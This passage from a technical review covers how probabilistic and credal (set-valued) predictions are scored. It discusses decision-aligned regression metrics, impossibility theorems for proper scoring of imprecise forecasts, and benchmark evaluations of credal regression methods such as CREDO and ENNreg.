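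For yes-or-no outcomes, earlier theory shows that, under mild conditions, every proper score is a weighted average of the losses from simple decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. Let c be the loss from a false alarm as a share of the combined loss from a false alarm and a missed case. The Brier score weights every value of c equally, while the NLL uses the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is largest when one kind of error causes far less loss than the other. The corresponding results for regression are less general, so Schneider and colleagues analyse particular decisions.

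Their main example for regression is a choice between using a prediction and abstaining at a fixed cost λ. In the solubility example, abstaining would mean paying for a laboratory measurement. The chemist uses the predicted mean if the predicted variance is at most λ, and then loses the squared error. Otherwise the chemist pays λ. If the true value is 11 mg/L, the three networks lead to these losses:

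| Network | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (mean 8, variance 1) | 0.5 | 9 | 9 |
| B (mean 10, variance 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C (mean 12, variance 4) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

When measurements are very cheap, the chemist always buys one, so the choice of network makes no difference. At λ = 2, a chemist who relies on network C pays for a measurement even though the network's prediction would have been good enough.

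The NLL of a Gaussian turns out to be an average of exactly these losses. Suppose every predicted variance is larger than some small number ε, and give each cost λ above ε the weight ε/λ². The chemist uses the prediction for all costs from σ² upwards, which contributes ε(y − μ)²/σ². The chemist abstains for all costs between ε and σ², which contributes ε log(σ²/ε). The sum is

ε [(y − μ)²/σ² + log(σ²/ε)]

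This equals 2ε times the NLL plus a constant, so it ranks models in the same order as the NLL. Without the lower limit ε, the integral is infinite and the NLL is not decision-aligned. Schneider and colleagues prove that the mean squared error, two calibration errors, the area under the rejection curve and a measure of error detection are not aligned with this decision either. The squared error, for example, ignores the predicted variance, so it does not reflect better decisions about when to abstain.

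They call the weighting behind the NLL "pathological" because half of the weight falls on penalties between ε and 2ε, where abstaining carries almost no penalty. This overstates the problem, because if the penalty λ is below every model's predicted variance, every model abstains and incurs the same loss, so those penalties do not affect the ranking. The weighting also has the advantage that a change of units does not alter the differences between models' NLLs, because giving a loss of size λ a weight of 1/λ² makes each doubling of the penalty count about equally. The objection does hold for inputs with very small predicted variances, which can dominate the NLL even if no real user faces such low penalties.

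Schneider and colleagues instead propose openly choosing plausible weights for the different abstention costs and using them to average the losses. In their experiments, they gave the most weight to an abstention cost of 10% of the target's variance. The resulting metric is also a proper score for the decision whether to abstain.

### How well the rankings matched

To measure agreement, Schneider and colleagues trained ten regression models on five UCI datasets, including wine quality and power plant output, with five-fold cross-validation and 100 random seeds. For each seed, they ranked the models by each metric and by the utility of the decisions. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs agree, though the paper's explanation gives 80%.

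In regression, most of the usual metrics showed little or no agreement with utility. The new metrics agreed best, but the experiment favoured them, because the costs used to compute utility came from the same distributions as the weights in the metrics. A sensitivity analysis partly eases this concern, since the new metrics' agreement fell only slightly when the most likely abstention cost rose from 10% to as much as 90% of the target's variance. Squared error agreed better with utility at high costs, as expected, because users then rarely abstain.

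The second regression task is less convincing. A user selects the k cases with the highest predicted value minus a penalty for predicted variance. The utility is the average actual value of those cases minus the same penalty, which is still based on the model's own predicted variance. If two models select the same cases, the one with smaller predicted variances therefore gets the higher utility, regardless of the outcomes. A model could even raise its utility by predicting zero variance, so agreement with this utility is weak evidence that a metric is useful.

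A case study on a Belgian wind farm used real prices. The operator sells electricity a day ahead and loses money if the forecast is wrong, so it can be better not to bid when the forecast is uncertain. The models trained on data from June to November 2024, and Schneider and colleagues computed the payoffs for December, resampling the days 100 times. The median agreement and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile were:

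| Metric | Kendall's τ with payoff | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NLL | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| Calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| New metric for abstention or selection | 0.16 for each | −0.16 to 0.38 and −0.11 to 0.42 |

The new metrics show only weak agreement, although Schneider and colleagues' description of it as the strongest and most stable is true of the medians. Ten models form 45 pairs, and a τ of 0.16 means that about 26 of them are in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing. Every range includes zero. One month of data from one wind farm is too little to establish which metric is best, but it shows that a good NLL does not guarantee a good payoff.

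Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting several utility metrics for different kinds of decision alongside the standard scores, choosing the weights from knowledge of the application before seeing results, and repeating the analysis with different weights. They leave the CRPS for single-number targets out of their experiments, although it is the headline score of ScoringBench and one of the main scores in TabReliBench. Their method also requires a single predictive distribution for each input, and they leave extending it to second-order predictions for future work.

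### Metric, dataset or chance?

*TabReliBench* measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the datasets and how much from the models. For dataset d and model m, it writes the average score over five splits as

score = overall mean + dataset effect + model effect + interaction

The interaction is the variation left after removing the average difficulty of each dataset and the average quality of each model. Suppose model 1 has CRPS values of 0.20 and 0.60 on two datasets, and model 2 has 0.24 and 0.56. Both models average 0.40, so the model effect is zero. The dataset effect accounts for 99% of the squared variation and the interaction for 1%. Only that 1% matters to a user choosing between the models, because it determines which model is better on each dataset.

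Among the foundation models, differences between datasets accounted for most of the variation in scores. The models mostly did well or badly on the same datasets when measured by R² and the CRPS. The interaction between model and dataset was larger for calibration, especially for coverage errors, so a model could have better coverage than its competitors on one dataset and worse coverage on another.

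Part of this apparent interaction is chance. When *TabReliBench* compared the five splits of each dataset, the interactions for coverage errors were less repeatable than those for predictive scores, and worst-slab coverage varied substantially with the split. Sampling error explains some of this. With 5,000 test cases, a model whose true coverage is exactly 90% will miss the target by about 0.3 percentage points on average. With the 600 test cases of a ScoringBench fold, the average miss is about 1 point. ScoringBench takes the absolute miss in each fold before averaging, so errors above and below the target do not cancel. If several models have coverage close to 90%, their order on such a measure is therefore largely random.

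It is also hard to predict which model will do best on a new dataset. *TabReliBench* tried to do so from up to 59 characteristics of each regression dataset, such as its size, the shape of the target's distribution and how strongly the features relate to the target. These characteristics helped predict whether the models as a group would have a good R² or CRPS. They did little to predict calibration, and for almost every metric they did not help predict which models would do better than the others.

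How researchers split and prepare the data can also change which model ranks first. Prior Labs also tested TabPFN-3.5 on BeyondArena, a benchmark of predictive performance in which some test rows come from later dates than the training data or from groups absent from it, such as a new hospital. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall, but tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks did better on the grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets. The benchmark's standard preparation removes the group identifier. Adding it back as an input moved TabPFN-3.5 from sixth place to first on grouped datasets with up to 100,000 rows.

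More random splits would reduce the noise in coverage rankings, and more datasets would narrow the uncertainty in mean ranks, but neither would remove disagreements that arise because the metrics measure different properties.

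## How can a set of distributions be scored?

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a predictive distribution once the outcome is known. A credal set contains many distributions, so the rule assigns it a range of penalties rather than a single one.

Suppose a method predicts that the target follows a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean m between −1 and 1, and the outcome is 0.5. The CRPS is 0.23 for the member with m = 0.5 and 0.99 for the member with m = −1. Including all mixtures of these Gaussians, which makes the set convex, changes neither figure. Widening the range of m has very different effects on the two ends:

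| Range of m | Lowest CRPS | Highest CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 only | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.23 | 2.94 |
| Any number | 0.23 | No limit |

If testers score a set by its best member, adding distributions to the set never worsens its score. The set of all distributions always gets a perfect score of 0, because it includes one that assigns probability 1 to the outcome that occurs. If testers score a set by its worst member, the set can never score better than any of its members. A developer could then keep any one distribution and delete the rest, which might improve the score and would never worsen it.

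Averaging the members' scores does not help either, because an average needs weights and a credal set has none. The CRPS is also convex, so the single distribution obtained by averaging the members scores at least as well as the members do on average. Testers could score that distribution instead, but then the width of the set would not directly affect the result.

### Why no ordinary score works

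These failures are not peculiar to the CRPS. In 2012 Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, generalise the theorem slightly and spell out the conditions behind it:

- **Extensionality:** the penalty depends only on the report and the outcome.
- **Continuity:** similar reports receive similar penalties.
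- **Quantifiability:** the penalty is a single non-negative number.
- **Admissibility:** if a report is acceptable from someone's point of view, so is any report that is at least as accurate whatever the outcome.
- **Strict immodesty:** from a rational person's point of view, only that person's own belief is acceptable.

Together, these conditions rule out imprecise beliefs. A single yes-or-no event, such as a solubility below 10 mg/L, shows why. Under the squared-error score, a precise forecast of 0.6 receives a penalty of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A score for the interval from 0.4 to 0.8 must also consist of two penalties, one for each outcome.

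Suppose the interval's penalty is 0.20 if the event happens and 0.40 if it doesn't. The precise forecast of 0.6 has a lower penalty either way, so a forecaster who believes the interval must also accept 0.6 as a report, which violates strict immodesty. If the penalties are instead 0.10 and 0.36, someone who believes exactly 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.204 for reporting the interval and 0.24 for reporting 0.6, so the score rewards false imprecision. Every other pair of penalties leads to one of these two problems, with some other precise forecast in place of 0.6, because the penalties of the precise forecasts form a continuous curve that separates the two cases.

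In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) call a score proper if the honest report does at least as well as any other under every distribution in the forecaster's credal set. They prove, in a setting that includes continuous outcomes, that a score can meet this requirement only if it does not depend on the report.

A forecaster who knows nothing considers every distribution plausible, including those that put all their probability on one outcome. Honest reporting must minimize the expected penalty under each of these distributions, so the report "anything is possible" can never receive a higher penalty than another report. But a forecaster who is sure of one particular Gaussian must also expect to do at least as well by reporting it as by reporting "anything is possible". Both conditions can hold only if the two reports receive the same penalty.

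This definition of propriety is demanding because the honest report must score best under every plausible distribution. Weaker requirements are possible, and philosophers disagree about which condition to drop. According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Jim Joyce would relax quantifiability. A tester would then report at least two numbers, such as accuracy and width, and accept that some pairs of methods cannot be ranked.

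Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler themselves reject strict immodesty, pointing out that someone who is 90% sure of rain need not think it irrational to be 90.1% sure. Without strict immodesty, an imprecise report may tie with a precise one, so a score can be proper but not strictly proper. Others have taken the theorem as a reason to reject imprecise beliefs. Schoenfield (2017) argued that anyone who values only accuracy can never be required to hold them.

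### Letting the user choose

Konek built a family of scores on the Hurwicz criterion, which judges an option by a weighted average of its best and worst expected results. If the best and worst CRPS in each Gaussian set are averaged in the same way, the ranking of the sets depends on the weight given to the best case. At an outcome of 0.5, the set with m from −1 to 1 beats the single Gaussian with mean 0 only if this weight is above 0.87. At an outcome of 2.5, the set with m from −3 to 3 beats the narrower set if the weight is above 0.72. The weight therefore sets the trade-off between caution and precision, and the data can't determine it.

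Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) studied users who prepare for the worst case. According to Singh and colleagues, Fröhlich and Williamson found that good scores and calibration, which go together for precise forecasts, can diverge for imprecise ones.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives a simple definition of calibration for intervals of probabilities, which requires the number of events that occur to lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. For example, if a model predicts for each of 1,000 compounds that the probability of being below 10 mg/L lies between 0.16 and 0.98, any count from 160 to 980 passes. A model that always gives the interval from 0 to 1 also passes, whatever the count.

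A score can conflict with this kind of calibration. Suppose outcomes follow a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 1, so that 31% of them are negative. The set with m from −1 to 1 allows anything from 16% to 84%, so it is calibrated at the threshold 0, while the single Gaussian with mean 0 is not, because it predicts 50%. The single Gaussian still gets the better worst-case score, because it is a member of the set.

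Singh and colleagues attribute the impossibility to indecision. The best report depends on which distribution in the credal set is used, and an ordinary score provides no way to choose between them. They therefore have the decision-maker who will use the forecast announce a rule for combining the distributions, such as taking the average or the worst case. The decision-maker then acts on the report and gives the forecaster a share of the resulting utility.

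The resulting score is proper for any such rule. But it isn't strictly proper for imprecise forecasts if the rule preserves preferences common to all the distributions. For example, if a forecaster knows that the chemist will average the three solubility networks, reporting only their average leads to the same action and reward as reporting all three.

Singh and colleagues restore strict propriety by making the rule random. The decision-maker announces only the probabilities of different weightings and draws the actual weights after the report. The forecaster cannot know which weights will be used, so they have to get every corner of the credal set right. This works if every weighting is possible and every distribution has its own best action. The score is no longer extensional, because it depends on a random draw as well as on the report and the outcome.

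This solution encourages honest forecasts, but it does not rank methods fairly on test data. Suppose the chemist's loss is the CRPS of the mixture, all weightings of the three networks are equally likely, and the laboratory measures 11 mg/L. The expected CRPS over the random weights is 0.89, while the plain average of the networks has a CRPS of 0.78. The gap of 0.11 is the same for every outcome, so a leaderboard based on this score would always rank the averaged ensemble above the credal set. Singh and colleagues assume that imprecise forecasters apply the same random weights to their own beliefs when they compare reports, and under that assumption honest forecasters still report the set.

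### How classification avoided the problem

Researchers in credal classification mostly score the decision made from a credal set instead of the set itself. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (Corani and Antonucci, 2012) describes the usual decision, in which one class dominates another if it is more probable under every distribution in the set, and the classifier returns all the classes that no other class dominates.

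Suppose a credal set has two corners, which assign probabilities of (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) to low, medium and high solubility. Medium and high both dominate low, but neither dominates the other, so the classifier returns "medium or high".

A simple score for such answers is discounted accuracy, written x below. It is 1 divided by the number of classes returned if the true class is among them, and 0 otherwise. An answer of "medium or high" gets 0.5 if either is right. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two also gets 0.5 on average in those cases, so this score places no value on admitting ignorance. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012) therefore convert discounted accuracy into a utility for users who prefer a cautious answer to a gamble. The two common versions are:

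u65 = −0.6x² + 1.6x

u80 = −1.2x² + 2.2x

| Classes returned, including the true one | x | u65 | u80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

u65 and u80 are named after the score they give an answer that lists two classes, one of them correct: 0.65 and 0.80. When only two classes are possible, the best policy is therefore to return both whenever the more likely class has a probability below 65% under u65, or below 80% under u80.

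Precise and credal classifiers can compete on these terms, but two different credal sets that lead to the same answer get the same score. The result also depends on which utility the tester picks. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, propose to find a user's own utility by asking questions. Their formula for a correct answer with k classes is

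u = (θ + (1 − θ)/k) / k

A θ of 1 gives discounted accuracy, 1.6 gives u65 and 2.2 gives u80. θ is restricted to between 1 and 3, because above 3 predicting a pair of classes that contains the true one would score higher than predicting the true class alone.

The procedure shows the user a few cases on which a precise classifier and a more cautious one gave different answers. It selects these cases so that the two classifiers would tie if θ were in the middle of the remaining range. At θ = 2, for example, a correct pair scores 0.75, so a precise classifier that is right 80% of the time ties with a cautious one that gives a correct single answer 65% of the time and a correct pair 20% of the time (0.65 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.80). A user who prefers the cautious classifier must have a θ above 2. Each answer therefore roughly halves the range.

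In tests on six datasets, the procedure needed at most 12 cases per round, or 32 to 42 over the five rounds listed. However, the users were simulated and always answered consistently with a fixed θ, which real people may not do.

### Adding a penalty for size

A score can also combine the best-case penalty with a charge for imprecision. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, do this for classifiers by converting every model's output to a credal set and computing

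score = distance + λ × non-specificity

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true label to the nearest corner of the set, which is the log score of the set's best corner. Non-specificity is an average of log |A| over groups of classes A, where |A| is the number of classes in the group and the weights are derived from the groups' lower probabilities. It is 0 for a single distribution and log K for the set of all distributions over K classes. The tester chooses λ, and lower scores are better.

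These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes:

| Prediction | Accuracy | Distance | Non-specificity | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep ensemble as a credal set | 94% | 0.031 | 0.385 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Deep ensemble, averaged | 94% | 0.195 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Random-set network | 93% | 0.398 | 0.009 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
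| Evidential network | 59% | 0.002 | 2.267 | 0.23 | 2.27 |

The evidential network has the smallest distance, although it classifies only 59% of the images correctly. Its sets are almost as large as possible (the maximum non-specificity for ten classes is 2.30). At λ = 0.1 it still scores better than the random-set network, a credal classifier that is correct 93% of the time. The random-set network ranks last among the six set-valued methods at λ = 0.1 and first at λ = 1.

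Whether imprecision improves the score also depends on λ. The credal version of the deep ensemble scores better than the average of the same networks if λ is below about 0.43, and worse if it is higher. Manchingal and colleagues recommend a low λ when the user can abstain and a high one when a decision is unavoidable, but they do not derive its value from the losses that errors cause.

### Why counting does not work for numbers

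The utilities and the non-specificity both rely on counting classes. A count has no unit, and the most precise correct answer is a single class. The size of an interval of numbers is its length, which has a unit and can be arbitrarily small.

For the solubility ensemble, the widest plausible 90% interval runs from 6.4 to 15.3 mg/L, a length of 8.9 mg/L. If we replace the number of classes with this length, x is 0.11 and u65 is 0.17. In g/L the length is 0.0089, so x is 112 and u65 falls below −7,000, although the interval is the same. The logarithm in the non-specificity works a little better, but like differential entropy it shifts with the unit and can be negative.

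Each way of removing the unit introduces a new choice. If we divide by the range of the targets, one extreme value can make every interval look short. Cutting the target into bins turns regression into classification, but the score then depends on the bin width and ignores the distance between bins. Dividing by the largest error the user can tolerate is more meaningful, but that tolerance differs between applications.

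Even in classification, the number of options in an answer can be a poor measure of how useful it is. Lopes de Souza and colleagues compare two answers for a photograph of a car, one listing three kinds of vehicle, including a car, and the other listing a car and an animal. The second answer is shorter, but a user may well prefer the first because its options are more alike. In regression this problem is unavoidable, since some wrong values are always closer to the truth than others.

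The interval score is the nearest regression counterpart to scoring the decision. Its coverage level determines how heavily misses count relative to width, and the score works for any credal method that outputs an interval, as CREDO does.

### Containment and area

For a credal set over numbers, two quantities are easy to define through its p-box. One is containment. If F_low and F_up are the lower and upper bounds on the cumulative distribution function and G is the true one, the p-box contains the truth if

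F_low(x) ≤ G(x) ≤ F_up(x) for every x

The other is the area between the bounds:

area = ∫ (F_up(x) − F_low(x)) dx

Suppose a method gives the correct shape for the distribution but only narrows the mean to between a and b. The two bounds are then the same curve shifted by b − a, so the area between them is b − a, in the unit of the target. It is 2 for the Gaussians with m from −1 to 1 and 6 for those with m from −3 to 3. For the three solubility networks, whose means run from 8 to 12 mg/L, it is about 4.0 mg/L.

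The area reflects disagreement about noise, which epistemic variance does not. For two networks that both predict 10 mg/L, with variances of 1 and 4, the area is 0.80 mg/L. But it depends only on the outermost curves, so removing network B from the solubility ensemble would barely change it, and adding one badly trained network could double it.

Checking containment directly requires the true distribution, so testers can do it only in simulations or where the same input has been measured many times. With one outcome per input, they can instead check imprecise calibration at a series of thresholds, but very wide sets always pass this check.

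Containment is also a strict test in the tails. If the truth is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the p-box for m from −1 to 1 fails, because the true curve falls outside the bounds below −1 and above 1. The largest violation is only 0.6 percentage points, so testers should report the size of the violation as well as whether the p-box passed.

The test is too lenient in another respect, because a p-box contains many distributions that the credal set does not. For example, the same p-box contains a distribution that never produces a value between −0.5 and 0.5, although every mixture of the Gaussians in the set gives such values a positive probability.

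Neither quantity is useful alone, because an infinitely wide p-box always contains the truth and a single wrong distribution has an area of zero. If one method's p-boxes contain the truth more often and also have a smaller area, that method is better. Otherwise, the comparison depends on how much extra area the user would accept for more frequent containment, which is the same trade-off that Konek's weight and λ represent.

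### Measuring the size of a credal set

The area is one of several measures of epistemic uncertainty for credal sets, most of them developed for classification. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) review the established ones in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*. They object that the entropy difference (the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest) has no clear meaning and needs a numerical search for every prediction. They also object that the computation needed for the generalised Hartley measure (the non-specificity described above) grows exponentially with the number of classes.

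Newer measures use distances between distributions. An integral probability metric is the largest difference, over a chosen collection of test functions, between a function's expected values under two distributions. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) extends this idea to lower and upper probabilities. It defines maximum mean imprecision as the largest gap, over the collection, between a function's upper and lower expected values.

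When the target is a number, the choice of test functions matters a great deal. If they are yes-or-no events, the measure is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event, which is 0.83 for the solubility ensemble. This gap has no unit, but it cannot exceed 1, so, like mutual information, it cannot distinguish very large disagreements from one another. If the only test function is the target itself, f(y) = y, the measure equals the area of the p-box, which keeps growing with the distance between the means but depends on the target's unit.

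| Measure | What happens when the target is a number |
| --- | --- |
| Entropy difference | The unit cancels, but the value grows only slowly as the means move apart |
| Generalised Hartley | A length replaces the count, so the value depends on the unit |
| Largest gap over events | No unit, but a ceiling of 1 |
| P-box area | No ceiling, but in the unit of the target |

The theory of Chau and colleagues applies to continuous targets, provided the test functions are bounded. The function f(y) = y is bounded only if the target has a limited range. They leave regression for future work and do not yet have a way to estimate their metrics from samples.

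González-García and colleagues work with the credal set itself instead of its lower and upper probabilities. Their three measures are:

- **Epistemic:** half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set.
- **Aleatoric:** the distance from a distribution to the nearest certain prediction, computed for every member and reported as a range.
- **Total:** the distance from the set's worst member to a certain prediction, for whichever certain prediction makes this distance smallest.

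For classification, they use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. If the probability that the solubility is below 10 mg/L lies between 0.16 and 0.98, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.41, the total uncertainty is 0.84, and the aleatoric uncertainty ranges from 0.02 to 0.50.

Total variation does not work for the solubility itself. A Gaussian gives every single number a probability of zero, so its distance from a prediction that is certain of one value is 1, however narrow the Gaussian is. The aleatoric and total measures would therefore be 1 for every compound.

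A better candidate is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. González-García and colleagues suggest it for classes that have an order. For the three networks, it gives an epistemic uncertainty of 2.0 mg/L, a total uncertainty of 2.2 mg/L and an aleatoric uncertainty ranging from 0.8 to 2.2 mg/L. The upper end is high because the credal set includes mixtures of networks A and C, which have two separate peaks, so disagreement between the networks also counts as possible noise. The proofs cover only finite sets of labels, and extensions beyond classification remain open.

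The experiments also tested only classification, not continuous targets. Chau and colleagues used ten models to build credal sets for four classification tasks and let the classifier abstain on the most uncertain cases. Their measure did about as well as the generalised Hartley measure and better than the entropy difference. González-García and colleagues ran a similar test on 64 tabular datasets. On the 59 with at most ten classes, the average area under the accuracy curve was 86.8% for their epistemic measure, 87.1% for the Hartley measure and 79.5% for the entropy difference. Their measure took 0.004 seconds per test set on average, compared with about 9 seconds for each of the other two.

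## How have credal and imprecise regression methods been tested so far?

Few credal methods predict numbers. *CLEAR* (2025) points out, for example, that an earlier credal proposal gave no concrete algorithm for regression, where the space of distributions is infinite-dimensional. *CREDO* avoids this problem by using only two quantiles of each plausible distribution, and it has the broadest tests of any credal regression method.

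### How CREDO builds an interval

For a 90% interval, the method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of the target, and draw many plausible versions of it. Cabezas and colleagues use a neural network and get 1,000 versions with Monte Carlo dropout.
2. At each input, discard the lowest lower limits and the highest upper limits, a share γ/2 of each. The most extreme limits that remain form the quantile envelope, from ℓ to u.
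3. For each held-out case, compute how far the outcome lies outside the envelope, counting the distance as negative if it lies inside. Sort the m distances and take the one at position 0.9(m + 1), rounded up. Call it τ.
4. Return the interval from ℓ − τ to u + τ.

Without trimming, the three solubility networks give an envelope of 6.4 to 15.3 mg/L. Suppose the envelopes were mostly too wide on the held-out compounds, so the correction τ is −1. The final interval is then 7.4 to 14.3 mg/L. Cabezas and colleagues split its width of 6.9 into three parts. The networks' own intervals are 4.4 wide on average (the aleatoric part), the envelope adds 4.5 (the epistemic part), and the correction removes 2.

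An adaptive variant trims less where training data are sparse, as measured by the distance to nearby training inputs. With the default settings, γ is 0.43 at a typical input and 0.28 at an input more isolated than 95% of the training data.

### Twelve datasets and five competitors

Cabezas and colleagues used 12 datasets of 1,030 to 54,000 rows. They trained on 56% of the rows, computed τ on 24% and tested on 20%, and repeated this 30 times with new random splits. The main competitor was conformalised quantile regression (CQR), which applies the same correction to a single pair of predicted quantiles. The other competitors were a variant of CQR and three methods that bring epistemic uncertainty into the conformal step in other ways.

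Besides marginal coverage, they report the interval score, which they call "scaled" although it stays in the target's unit. They also report a length ratio, which is the average interval length on outliers divided by the average length on ordinary cases. The outliers are the 5% of test inputs that look most isolated after the features are compressed to two dimensions, and the ordinary cases are the 20% that look most central. An appendix adds the coverage on outliers. These are some of the results for the adaptive variant and CQR, with CREDO first in each pair:

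| Dataset | Interval score | Length ratio | Coverage on outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concrete strength | 26.5 / 28.6 | 1.15 / 0.83 | 92% / 87% |
| School test scores | 975 / 1,008 | 0.99 / 0.90 | 87% / 79% |
| Power plant output | 17.7 / 15.3 | 1.05 / 0.88 | 91% / 85% |
| Superconductivity | 44.2 / 43.8 | 1.09 / 1.14 | 91% / 87% |
| Wave energy | 86,700 / 126,700 | 1.25 / 1.16 | 84% / 85% |

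Cabezas and colleagues count the adaptive variant among the best methods by interval score on 9 of the 12 datasets. It has the lowest average score on 6 of these and is statistically tied with the best method on the other 3.

These results are hard to attribute to the credal set, because CREDO used a neural network while all its competitors used CatBoost, which is based on decision trees. On the wave-energy data, the two CREDO variants scored 86,700 and 96,700 (lower is better), while the five competitors scored between 122,400 and 135,300. On the power-plant data the order reversed, with CREDO at 17.7 and 18.3 and the competitors between 15.3 and 16.3. The scores cluster by type of model, which suggests that the differences arise because the network predicts wave energy better than the trees do, and power-plant output worse. Running CQR on the same network would have separated the effect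 of the credal set from that of the network.

The two CREDO variants share a network. The adaptive variant had the better interval score on all 12 datasets, but the two had nearly the same length ratio on most of them. The adaptive variant's advantage may therefore come from trimming by a different amount overall rather than from widening the intervals where data are sparse. Comparing it with several fixed values of γ would help to separate the two explanations.

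### Was the extra width needed?

The adaptive variant had a higher length ratio than CQR on nine datasets and a lower one on three. Cabezas and colleagues treat a higher ratio as better, but the ratio does not depend on the outcomes, so a developer could raise it without limit by widening the intervals on isolated inputs. The right value also differs between datasets, and it can be below 1 if the isolated cases are less noisy.

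Coverage on outliers is a better check because the conformal guarantee does not extend to subgroups. The outlier results mostly favor CREDO. On the school data, CQR covered 79% of outliers and CREDO covered 87%. Cabezas and colleagues report that both CREDO variants came closest to 90% on 9 of the 12 datasets.

However, a higher length ratio does not always come with better coverage of outliers. On superconductivity, CREDO had the lower length ratio but covered the outliers better. On wave energy, it widened its intervals more than CQR did but still covered only 84% of the outliers. For concrete, each test set contains only about ten outliers and the margins of error on the two coverage figures overlap, so it is unclear whether 1.15 or 0.83 is closer to the right ratio.

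None of these measures tests the credal set itself, because the conformal correction can hide its errors. Suppose one envelope extends 2 mg/L further at both ends than another for every compound. Every outcome then lies 2 mg/L deeper inside it, τ falls by 2 mg/L, and the final intervals are identical. A badly overconfident credal set can therefore have the same interval score, length ratio and coverage as a correct one. The envelope's coverage before correction would reveal the difference, but the published tables include only the corrected intervals. Cabezas and colleagues also simulated data with known distributions, including one dataset with only 1% of its cases in the middle region. They plotted how the widths change, but they could also have counted how often the envelope contained the true quantiles.

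The conformal step cannot supply the missing information about ignorance either. It gives each possible outcome a p-value based on how many held-out errors are at least as large as the error that outcome would imply. These p-values define a credal set of their own. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) proves that for common regression methods, any uncertainty measure computed from the p-values alone is the same for every input. With n held-out cases, for example, the entropy difference is always log₂(n + 1). A measure can distinguish inputs only if it also uses the positions or widths of the intervals.

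### Sets of regression curves

An older approach returns a set of curves instead of a set of distributions. Cattaneo and Wiencierz (2011), in *Likelihood-based Imprecise Regression*, designed it for imprecise data, such as an income bracket instead of an exact income. For each candidate curve, they estimate a range for a chosen quantile of its errors, such as the median. In an earlier conference paper, *Regression with Imprecise Data* (2011), they describe the selection rule as interval dominance, which excludes a curve if its whole range lies above another's. If the median error is between 200 and 500 euros for one curve, between 400 and 700 for a second and between 600 and 900 for a third, the rule excludes only the third.

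Part of the resulting imprecision would remain however much data one collected. Cattaneo and Wiencierz illustrate this with a yes-or-no variable that is sometimes missing. With 21 ones, 11 zeros and 6 missing values, the plausible probability of a one runs from 0.39 to 0.84. With 651 ones, 213 zeros and 98 missing values, it runs from 0.65 to 0.80. Even with infinitely many cases in the same proportions as the second example, it would run from 0.68 to 0.78, because the missing values could all be ones or all be zeros. CREDO's envelope, by contrast, shrinks to the true quantiles as data accumulate if its model is correctly specified, so the sizes of the two kinds of set mean different things.

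Cattaneo and Wiencierz applied the method to age and income data from the 2008 German General Social Survey and obtained a relatively large set of plausible curves. They attribute the set's size to uncertainty in the data. This explanation is reasonable, but an overcautious method would also return a large set, and the result can't be checked against the true curve because nobody knows it for a real survey.

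### Random fuzzy numbers

Denœux (2022), in *An Evidential Neural Network Model for Regression Based on Random Fuzzy Numbers*, introduced a network called ENNreg that outputs a p-box. It places reference points, called prototypes, among the inputs. Each prototype makes its own prediction, which counts for more the closer the prototype is to the new input. The combined output has three numbers: a mean μ, a variance σ² and a precision h, which measures the amount of evidence. The lower and upper expected values are

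μ ± √(π/(2h))

The area of the p-box, between its lower and upper cumulative distribution functions, is 2.5 when h is 1 and 25 when h is 0.01. When h is infinite, the output is an ordinary Gaussian.

Denœux trained ENNreg on two thirds of the rows in each of four UCI datasets and compared its mean squared error with that of six other methods, including two earlier evidential models, a random forest and a Gaussian process. ENNreg had the lowest error on most of the datasets and lost only to the random forest on concrete strength. But the squared error depends only on the predicted mean μ. Multiplying every prototype's precision by 100 would shrink the p-boxes to a tenth of their area and leave every mean unchanged, so this test cannot detect false precision.

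Denœux tested the intervals on a simulated example. Each interval's lower limit came from the upper bound of the p-box and its upper limit from the lower bound, which is also how CREDO's envelope relates to its p-box. The 50%, 90% and 99% intervals covered 76%, 96% and 99.7% of 1,000 test outcomes, so they were too wide, especially at the 50% level. The training inputs had a gap between −1 and 1, where the intervals widened as intended. The test inputs had the same gap, so the coverage figures do not show whether the intervals widened by the right amount there.

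The degree of caution also depends on how the training loss weights two terms, one that favours precise outputs and one that favours vague ones. Denœux gave the first term a weight of 0.9 on all the real datasets. Using this loss to compare methods would raise the same problem as using the other scores with a tunable weight.

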